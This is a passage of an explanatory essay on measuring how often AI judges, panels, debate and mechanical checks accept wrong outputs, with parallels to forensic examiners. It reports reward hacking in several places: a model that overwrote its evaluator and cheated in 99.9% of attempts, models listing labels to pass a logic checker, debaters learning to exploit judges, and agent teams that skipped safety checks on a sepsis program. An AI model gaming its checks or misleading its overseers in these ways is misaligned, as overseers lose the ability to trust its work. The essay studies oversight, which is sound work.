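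In the firearms study, Monson and colleagues gave an interval of 0.305% to 1.42% for the rate of false identifications of bullets, which allows for differences between examiners. If they had treated the 2,842 comparisons as independent, the interval would have been about 0.43% to 1.09%. An interval as wide as the published one would need only about a third as many comparisons if they were independent.

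A sound limit on the average error rate doesn't apply to every verifier. In that study, most examiners made no false identifications of bullets, but the two with the most errors made 4 in 18 comparisons and 4 in 22. An examiner with no errors in 18 comparisons could claim an individual upper limit no lower than 15%. Testing one person on 300 wrong items may take months, but testing an AI judge on them can take minutes.

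### From false acceptances to wrong outputs in use

Users care mostly about the false discovery rate, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. To calculate it, let *b* be the base rate, *f* the false acceptance rate and *a* the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. Then

false discovery rate = *bf* / (*bf* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

This is Bayes' rule applied to acceptance. For a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong outputs and 95% of correct ones, it gives:

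| Outputs that are wrong before checking | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% |

The same verifier can therefore be good enough for routine work but useless for problems the generator rarely solves. Its false acceptance rate and false discovery rate are equal only when half the outputs are wrong.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *a*/*f*, which is 19 for this verifier. PCAST gives the equivalent formula for forensic matches but notes that people may disagree about the starting odds. Some statisticians would use even odds when police compare a print with one suspect's, and 100,000 to 1 against when the match came from searching 100,000 prints. The starting odds are easier to establish for AI outputs, because experts can check a random sample of the generator's work.

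An upper limit on the false discovery rate requires upper limits on *f* and *b* and a lower limit on *a*. Suppose a test shows that the judge accepts at most 1% of wrong outputs and at least 90% of correct ones, and that at most 8% of outputs are wrong. Then at most about 0.1% of accepted outputs are wrong. But each limit has up to a 5% chance of failing, so confidence in the result is guaranteed to be only 85%. To keep it at 95%, the tester can calculate each limit at 98.3% confidence. If the judge accepts none of 300 wrong outputs, this raises the limit on *f* from 1% to 1.4%.

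A more direct method is to have experts check a random sample of the outputs that the verifier accepted. If they check 300 and find none wrong, the upper limit on the false discovery rate is 1%. By comparison, finding 300 wrong outputs to test the verifier would take about 6,000 checks at a base rate of 5%. However, the direct method reveals little about the verifier, because one that accepted everything would also pass if the generator rarely made mistakes. The result would no longer hold once the generator made more of them.

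### Correcting a score given by a fallible judge

Developers often report the share of outputs that an AI judge accepted as if it were the share that are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025; ICML 2026) corrects such scores with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If a share *c* of outputs are correct, the judge accepts a share *p* = *ac* + *f*(1 − *c*). Solving for *c* gives

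*c* = (*p* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*).

A judge might accept 96% of correct outputs and 75% of wrong ones, much like the typical judge of feedback on student programs. If it accepts 87% of a generator's outputs, then (0.87 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 57%, are correct, so the acceptance rate is 30 points too high as an estimate of the share that are correct. With this judge, the acceptance rate is too high whenever fewer than about 95% of outputs are correct, and slightly too low above that.

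The corrected score can be very uncertain. Suppose the judge scored *n* outputs, and experts measured its error rates on *m*₀ wrong and *m*₁ correct outputs. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *c*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *c*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* − *f*)².

With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 expert-labelled ones of each kind, the 95% interval around the 57% is about 23 percentage points either way. Judging a million more outputs would narrow this only to about 20 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the expert labels. Dividing by (*a* − *f*)² magnifies that uncertainty, because this judge accepts wrong outputs almost as readily as correct ones. An error of one point in the acceptance rate moves the corrected score by nearly five points.

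Lee and colleagues adjust the formula for small samples by adding a few imaginary verdicts to each count. In simulations of a judge that accepted 90% of correct and 30% of wrong outputs, their 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw acceptance rate almost never contained it, except near the point where the judge's false acceptances and false rejections cancel out.

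Experts could instead label a random sample of 200 of the generator's outputs and ignore the judge, which would narrow the interval from about 23 points either way to about 7. A judge saves expert labels only if it is good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. According to the formula by Lee and colleagues, a judge whose two error rates are equal saves labels only if both are below about 15%, and near that limit only when about half the outputs are correct. At 5%, it saves labels as long as between 6% and 94% of outputs are correct.

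Current judges often fail this condition. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, in 56 pairings. On text questions, correcting the judge's score needed fewer expert labels than direct checking in only 6 pairings. On questions with images, it never did. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken about four times as many expert labels as direct checking. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, would have needed about a third fewer labels than direct checking. These figures assume unlimited free verdicts and ignore the work of finding enough wrong answers to label, so real savings would be smaller.

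Testers can make direct checking somewhat more efficient by using the generator's stated confidence. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and combined the results. With 200 labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many labels went to small groups. The stated confidence did not have to be accurate for proportional sampling to work.

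The correction can't be computed if the judge accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, because the denominator is then zero. It can also give impossible answers. If the lenient judge above accepted only 70% of a new set of outputs, the formula would give −24% as the share of correct ones. Software may report this as zero, but a negative result could mean that the judge's error rates have changed.

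The most serious problem is a change between the labelled outputs and the new ones, because the formula assumes that *a* and *f* are the same for both. The base rate may differ, and Lee and colleagues show that tolerating this difference gives their method an advantage over several others, including prediction-powered inference, which adds the judge's average error on labelled outputs to its score on new ones. But a new generator can change *f* as well as the base rate. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of a weak generator's wrong maths answers and 83% of a strong one's. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers from either, and 60% of the strong generator's answers are correct. It then accepts 87% of all the strong generator's answers, and a correction that uses 32% for *f* raises the score to 95%, further from the true 60%.

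As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and combining the corrected scores. This would also help with the effects of polish, as long as the tester knows which features matter and has enough labels in each group. No version of the correction identifies which accepted outputs are wrong.

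### How base rates change the verifier

The formulas above also assume that a verifier's error rates stay the same when the base rate changes. This is often false for people, who miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and mammogram reading.

*The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification* (Growns and Kukucka, 2021) tested whether the share of matching pairs affects how people judge fingerprints. In the study, 287 people each judged 100 pairs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% matched, and half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. When most pairs matched, participants more often declared a match between prints from different people, but only if they received feedback. This was mainly because their threshold for declaring a match changed, while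 their ability to tell matches from non-matches stayed about the same.

Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, repeated the test with forensic science students and untrained people, all of whom received feedback. Participants wrongly accepted 45% of the non-matching pairs when half of all pairs did not match, and 70% when only 10% did not match. The students were as susceptible as the untrained participants. Asking participants to compare the prints region by region did not help, and Growns and colleagues note that earlier remedies, such as warnings and enforced delays, had largely failed too.

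The increase from 45% to 70% in non-matches accepted affects users less than its size suggests, because participants also accepted more of the true matches, 87% instead of 71%. If 10% of pairs don't match, the rates from the balanced test would give a false discovery rate of 6.6%, and participants' actual rates give 8.2%. But the balanced test greatly overestimates the share of non-matches they catch, at 55% instead of 30%.

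None of the participants were working examiners, who generally do much better on fingerprints. Examiners also seldom learn whether they were right, and the 2021 experiment found no base-rate effect when participants got no feedback. The effect may therefore be weaker in casework, unless examiners learn from experience in other ways that most of their comparisons match. Nobody knows what proportion of casework comparisons match, but Growns and colleagues think examiners probably see far more matches than non-matches. In the newest fingerprint study, 80% of pairs did not match, so its low false positive rate might not carry over to casework.

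In the fake-ID experiments in *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever kind of document, real or fake, was rarer, even when the rarer kind made up 20% of the total. Fakes probably make up less than 1% of the documents that real screeners see, so the paper predicts that screeners will miss more of them in practice.

People who oversee AI agents may also check less carefully when nothing seems wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked an agent's work, some of which had defects that caused no visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The samples are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If the pattern is real, a test with many obvious failures will overestimate how well people catch hidden defects.

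A test of human reviewers should therefore have about the same share of wrong outputs as their ordinary work, which makes testing slow. If reviewers check 1,000 outputs a week and a tester adds 20 wrong ones, collecting 300 verdicts on the added outputs takes 15 weeks. A faster test with half the outputs wrong is still useful for comparing reviewers, but it may greatly underestimate the false acceptance rate in their ordinary work.

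There seems to be no equivalent experiment on AI judges that varied only the share of wrong outputs. A judge that reads each output in a fresh session cannot infer from earlier outputs how common errors are, so the effect should not arise. It could arise if the judge reads several outputs in one prompt or can see its earlier verdicts.

*Judged in Company* (2026) shows that when a model judges items in batches, the other items in the batch affect its decisions. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged the same 2,000 items in random batches of 25. Putting the items into different batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and short student answers, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than rewording the instructions or renaming the items did. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Both the text of the other items and the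 model's own earlier verdicts influenced its decisions.

Because the batches were random, this experiment does not show whether judges become more lenient when errors are rare. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes research in which AI judges gave documents lower scores after reading highly relevant ones. A judge that behaved like this would instead become stricter when most outputs were good. The safest procedure is to give the judge one output at a time, both in the test and in use. Testing a judge on single outputs is a poor guide to how it performs in batches, since even the majority verdict from 15 random batches differed from the single-item verdict in 8% to 18% of decisions.

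### How long a bound lasts

An upper limit applies only to the conditions of the test. A useful statement of it might read: "On 300 wrong answers to tax questions, randomly sampled from generator G in November, judge J with prompt P made no false acceptances, so the 95% upper limit is 1%." Changing any of these conditions can invalidate the limit:

| Change | Limit on false acceptances | Limit on false discoveries |
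|---|---|---|
| More outputs are wrong, but the errors are of the same kinds | Holds for an AI judge that sees one output at a time, but perhaps not for people | Recalculate |
| New or further trained generator | Test again | Test again |
| New judge, prompt or decision threshold | Test again | Test again |
| New subject or type of task | Test again | Test again |
| More attempts per task | Holds for each attempt | Recalculate |

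Training the generator further invalidates the limit, and so does replacing it, even with one that makes fewer mistakes. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a fixed verifier of reasoning steps became less accurate as the generator changed during training. They also note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs.

A newer or larger version of a judge may be no more accurate than the one it replaces. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges of four sizes and four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four sets of outputs with known human verdicts. No judge was best on every set. Only one single-step upgrade, from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size, brought a clear improvement, and only on two of the sets. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on a set designed to mislead judges but fell from 60% to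 53% on technical support answers, though that fall could be due to chance.

These figures measure accuracy or agreement with human verdicts, so they do not show how the false acceptance rate changed, which is another reason to test again. If a company offers a judge online and updates it without notice, users should ask for a fixed version or assume that the bound no longer holds after each update.

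The share of outputs that the judge accepts is easy to monitor but hard to interpret, because a rise may mean either that the generator has improved or that its mistakes have become more convincing. Telling which has happened requires outputs with known answers.

A tester can use planted errors as an alarm between full tests. Suppose 50 go into the queue each week, the judge normally accepts 5% of them, and the tester investigates whenever it accepts 7 or more. False alarms would occur in about 1% of weeks. If the judge's rate rose to 20%, the alarm would have about a 90% chance of going off each week. If the rate only doubled to 10%, the chance would be 23%, so the change could easily go unnoticed for a month. The alarm also cannot detect a rise that affects only natural errors, so the tester still needs to check a fresh random sample of the generator's outputs occasionally.

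## Using several verifiers, debate and mechanical checks

A developer whose AI judge accepts too many wrong outputs can add a second judge, an opponent that argues against the output, or a program that checks part of it. How much each one lowers the false acceptance rate depends on how often it catches errors that the first judge misses.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose that all available judges accept the same 5% of wrong outputs, perhaps because they learned the same misconception from similar training data. On the other 95%, each judge errs independently 20% of the time. If an output passes only when all *k* judges accept it, then

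false acceptance rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^*k*.

| Judges who must all accept | False acceptance rate | Rate if all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.03% | 0.08% |

The second judge removes almost two thirds of the false acceptances. The next three remove little, and no number of judges gets the rate below 5%. Someone who measured 24% for one judge and assumed that the judges' errors were independent would expect five judges to accept fewer than one wrong output in 1,000, but the true rate is about 60 times higher. Testing the whole panel as if it were one verifier is safer. This means giving every judge the same wrong outputs and counting how many the panel accepts.

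Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of real judges overlap. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.391. The formula for grouped test items in the previous section also works for judges:

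effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. On 319 items they all gave the same answer, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of items, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying the best judge requires an answer key. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

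Using judges from different developers reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 for two models from the same developer to about 0.39. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. When the judges reasoned before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.46.

People disagree on many of Kohli's items, so some of the shared "errors" may be cases where most annotators chose a doubtful answer. This can't explain all of them, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and it had 2.0 in a separate test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers. A more serious limitation for our purpose is that the number of effective votes covers errors of every kind, so it can't be converted into a false acceptance rate. Two panels with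 the same average correlation can differ widely in the share of wrong outputs that every judge accepts.

### Unanimous verdicts and second examiners

When errors have a common cause, unanimous agreement can be a bad sign. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) modelled this for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that in 1% of line-ups something makes the suspect conspicuous, and each witness then picks that person 90% of the time, guilty or not.

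Gunn and colleagues calculate that if guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, three unanimous witnesses make guilt about 94% likely, but ten make it only about 59% likely. The witnesses' memories are so poor that all ten would pick out a guilty person in a fair line-up only about once in 700 times, so their agreement suggests that the line-up was biased. No number of unanimous witnesses raises the probability of guilt to 95%. Under ancient Jewish law, a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant whom all of them condemned. The calculation supports this rule, though Gunn and colleagues concede that judges who confer are not independent and that the exact numbers are unreliable.

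The same thing can happen with AI judges. Suppose each judge in the earlier example also accepts 90% of correct outputs, independently of the others. One acceptance then multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 3.8. Two unanimous judges multiply the odds by 9.2, four by 12.7, five by 11.7 and ten by 7.0. The multiplier falls after four judges because each added judge rejects some correct outputs, while the 5% of wrong outputs in the shared blind spot always pass. This decline depends on judges disagreeing fairly often about correct work. If each judge accepted 99% of correct outputs, the multiplier would level off at about 19 and barely fall. For most panels, then, adding more unanimous approvals provides little extra reassurance, but it isn't a sign that the output is wrong.

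Fingerprint laboratories have a second examiner check the first one's conclusion. Some evidence suggests that this works when the second examiner is independent. In the FBI's 2011 study, other participants examined the same pairs of prints without knowing anyone else's verdict, and their verdicts would have exposed all six false identifications. Six errors are too few to show how often a second examiner would miss a false identification.

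The danger is greatest with close non-matches. At the study's average false positive rate of 0.1%, two examiners with independent errors would both wrongly match a pair about once in a million times. But on one of the two close non-matches in the proficiency test that Koehler and Liu analysed, 27 of 96 conclusions were false matches. Two conclusions picked at random from these would both be wrong nearly 8% of the time, even if neither examiner influenced the other, because the same resemblance misled both. A second examiner who knows the first verdict, as in the Mayfield case, may be even less likely to disagree.

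### Majority, veto and unanimity

A panel also needs a rule for combining its verdicts, and this rule acts as its decision threshold. Jain and colleagues compared several rules using their 14 judges of feedback on students' programs. A simple majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments and accepted about 81%, so it was about as lenient as a typical panel member.

They got better results with a minority veto, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges objected. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones. Rejecting a comment after a single objection would still have let through about 26% of the invalid comments, because no judge objected to them. It would also have rejected up to 42% of the valid comments, because all 14 judges approved 58% of them. The true loss may be well below 42%, because a comment also missed full approval if one judge's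 verdict was unreadable.

In a batch of 1,000 comments with 75 invalid, about the proportion in the experiment, the four-vote veto would stop 23 invalid comments and lose 42 valid ones. The one-vote veto would stop about 55 invalid comments and lose up to 390 valid ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to rejected comments. Losing valid ones matters little if the generator can easily replace them, but most of the saving disappears if a teacher has to read every rejected comment.

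The veto mainly makes the panel stricter. With the veto, the panel's *d′*, which measures how well a verifier separates right from wrong, is about 1.2, compared with about 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. So the thirteen additional judges seem to have added very little ability to recognise invalid comments.

Jain and colleagues chose four votes to estimate what share of each generator's comments was valid, rather than to catch errors. With four votes, the panel's acceptance rate came closest to the experts' figure, within 2.8 percentage points, because false acceptances and false rejections largely cancelled out. They needed the experts' labels to find the best number of votes, so a new task would require new labels.

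An unreadable verdict in effect counts as an objection under a rule that counts approvals, and as an approval under a rule that counts objections. After the researchers repaired most of the unreadable verdicts, the majority rule's largest error in estimating the share of valid comments fell from 14.8 points to 4.8, while the veto's results hardly changed. The veto is more stable, but that is because it lets comments through when judges fail to answer.

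All of these rules assume that each member of the panel does its own checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents check less when they work in a team. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager split the program among eight coding agents. The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together: catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

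With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it endangered patients, and to attempt a repair when they did notice. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. However, the model that labelled the agents' transcripts already knew how many patients each program had missed, which may have strengthened the measured link between the behaviours and the missed cases.

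Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything, and in some versions they told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The agents did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start and one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. This combination also worked best when the agents built a news recommender, though the missed checks explained less of the gap there.

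These experiments used only Claude models. They measured how teams traded safety against cost, so they provide no false acceptance rates, but they suggest one reason a panel might perform worse than its members' individual test results imply. If each verifier checks only one part of an output, or expects another to find the serious errors, the panel may never check whether the whole output works.

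### Debate

In debate, two equally capable models argue before a judge, which is a person or a weaker model. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. When debate is used to verify an output, one model defends it and the other attacks it. The attacker can be as capable as the generator, so it may find a subtle mistake that the judge would miss, and the judge then has to assess only the disputed point. Polish should also sway the judge less, since both sides write equally well.

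The judge remains a weak point. If its errors are random, the protocol can ask similar questions several times and use the most common answer. This does not help if the judge is consistently wrong about a certain kind of question, and a debater trained to win may learn to steer the argument towards such questions. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, and a dishonest debater can choose which of 50 unrelated questions will decide the debate. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A judge's error rate on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to its error rate in debates.

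One proposed remedy lets the attacker overrule the judge on a small share of questions, such as 1%. An output then passes only if the case for it does not depend on any particular 1% of the judge's answers. In theory this protects against a judge that is wrong on up to 1% of questions, even if nobody knows which ones, provided that the debaters have unlimited ability and the 1% refers to the questions that arise in debates. It may also block a correct output if the case for it depends on a few specialised judgments, because the attacker can overrule those.

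*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) raises a further objection, which concerns AI agents that do safety research. Debate and similar protocols break a large question into smaller ones and assume that a person can answer each of them correctly. In research, some of the smaller questions call for judgments on which experts disagree, such as how well an experiment's results on one model apply to another.

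Their second objection is that debate handles correlated evidence badly. Suppose ten research papers each support the conclusion that a new AI system has no hidden aims. Each paper has its own 10% chance of being misleading, and all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false. Treating the papers as independent puts the chance that all ten mislead at one in ten billion, when it is at least 5%. A debate about any single paper may find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake is in treating the papers as independent. Debate breaks a claim into deductive steps and has no good method for combining uncertain judgments that depend on one another.

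An attacker could point out the shared assumption, but only if it recognises it and can persuade the judge that it matters. Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and the argument applies mainly to conclusions drawn from a large body of evidence. Shared assumptions are much less of a problem for a program or a mathematical solution, where the attacker can win by showing one mistake.

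Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well a judge does against much more capable debaters. It measured capability by Elo ratings from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games in 11. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate for debate was 51.7%.

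Debate's 51.7% success rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Overseers succeeded only 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in the paper's other three contests, but a player who acts at random almost never wins those. The 51.7% is also extrapolated from trend lines, on the assumption that overseers use the best possible chain of intermediate models, each helping to oversee a stronger one. The results were more encouraging on three of four sets of questions, where more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

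*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 human participants across several procedures. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters in short written debates about technologies that most people know little about. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. By design, about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

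Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single model argued for either the true or the false statement and answered the participant's questions, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group began below 50%, so participants who simply guessed again would also have improved. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. With so few people, both the difference between 57.6% and 50% and the final gap between the groups could be due to chance. Participants who had read a debate still chose the false statement 42% of the time.

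Combining people's separate verdicts raised accuracy more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among participants did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. Confident verdicts were right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A system could therefore act only on confident verdicts, but about a quarter of those would still be wrong.

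AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% when it read debates, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges often knew the answer beforehand, so there was as much room for a debate to mislead them as to help them.

The researchers also set up panels of AI judges, prompting some to hold true beliefs and others false ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different developers, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. So mixing models may help when judges discuss their reasons, though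 it did little for Kohli's panel, which only voted. Judges prompted to hold false beliefs may argue differently from judges that reach wrong answers on their own.

Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that debate helps judges most when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. The review also cites two studies from 2026 that used debate in training. In one, debaters trained against a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback.

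### Tests and proof checkers

Fluency, confidence and reputation have no effect on programs that run tests or check proofs. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, its kernel, can check every step of a proof. The kernel rejects an invalid step however persuasive the explanation is. If the formal statement exactly matches what the user wanted to know, the false acceptance rate is practically zero.

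However, the formal statement can be wrong. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. The proof would be valid even though the program is useless. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A valid proof can also be useless if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction.

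Such mistakes are common even in published tests of mathematical ability. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks for formal proof that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Some statements were trivially true, so proving them showed nothing, while others were impossible to prove, so even a correct solution would fail. The survey also describes a system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements and tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 15.5% were wrong. The proof checker was probably not at fault, since a mistranslated answer can have a valid proof.

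Software tests are weaker than proofs because they try only some of the possible inputs. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, the set of short Python functions, to 80 times their original number, models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. On a set of real software repair tasks, a program deliberately searched for faulty repairs that would pass the official tests. It found one for 18.4% of tasks on the first attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. Repeated attempts therefore make a test suite more likely to accept faulty work, as they do with an AI judge.

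A checker may also test something easier than the real task. In a logic benchmark in the survey, models had to find a general rule that explained a set of examples, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. Some models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In another experiment, the model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end of training, it was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. The generator must therefore have no access to the checker's files.

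Repeating a mechanical check runs into the same limit as adding judges. Gunn and colleagues give the example of the Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographic software uses to check whether a number is prime. A number that isn't prime passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4, so 64 rounds should let it through at most once in 2^128 times. But a random memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. If *p* is the probability of such an error, then after *k* rounds

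false acceptance rate = 4^−*k* × (1 − *p*) + *p*.

This is the formula for judges with a shared blind spot, with *p* in place of the 5%. For a program that has been in memory for a month, Gunn and colleagues put *p* at about 2.6 × 10^−13. That is more than 2^80 times the intended rate, and further rounds cannot reduce it. Error-correcting memory almost eliminates the problem because it removes the common cause.

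For most users of tests and proofs, a wrong statement of what to check is a much bigger risk than faulty computer memory. Someone still has to judge whether the statement or the tests capture what the user wanted, but these are often much shorter than the work itself. A developer can also measure the tests' false acceptance rate by running them on programs known to be wrong.

An AI judge can then read whatever passes the tests. If *f*₁ is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and *f*₂ is the share of those accepted programs that the judge also accepts, then

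combined false acceptance rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂.

This formula doesn't assume independence, but *f*₂ has to be measured on wrong programs that have already passed the tests. Suppose the tests accept 15% of wrong programs. The judge accepts 35% of all wrong programs but 70% of those that pass the tests, because the tests have already removed many of the obvious errors. The combined rate is then 10.5%, twice the 5.25% that results from using 35% for *f*₂.
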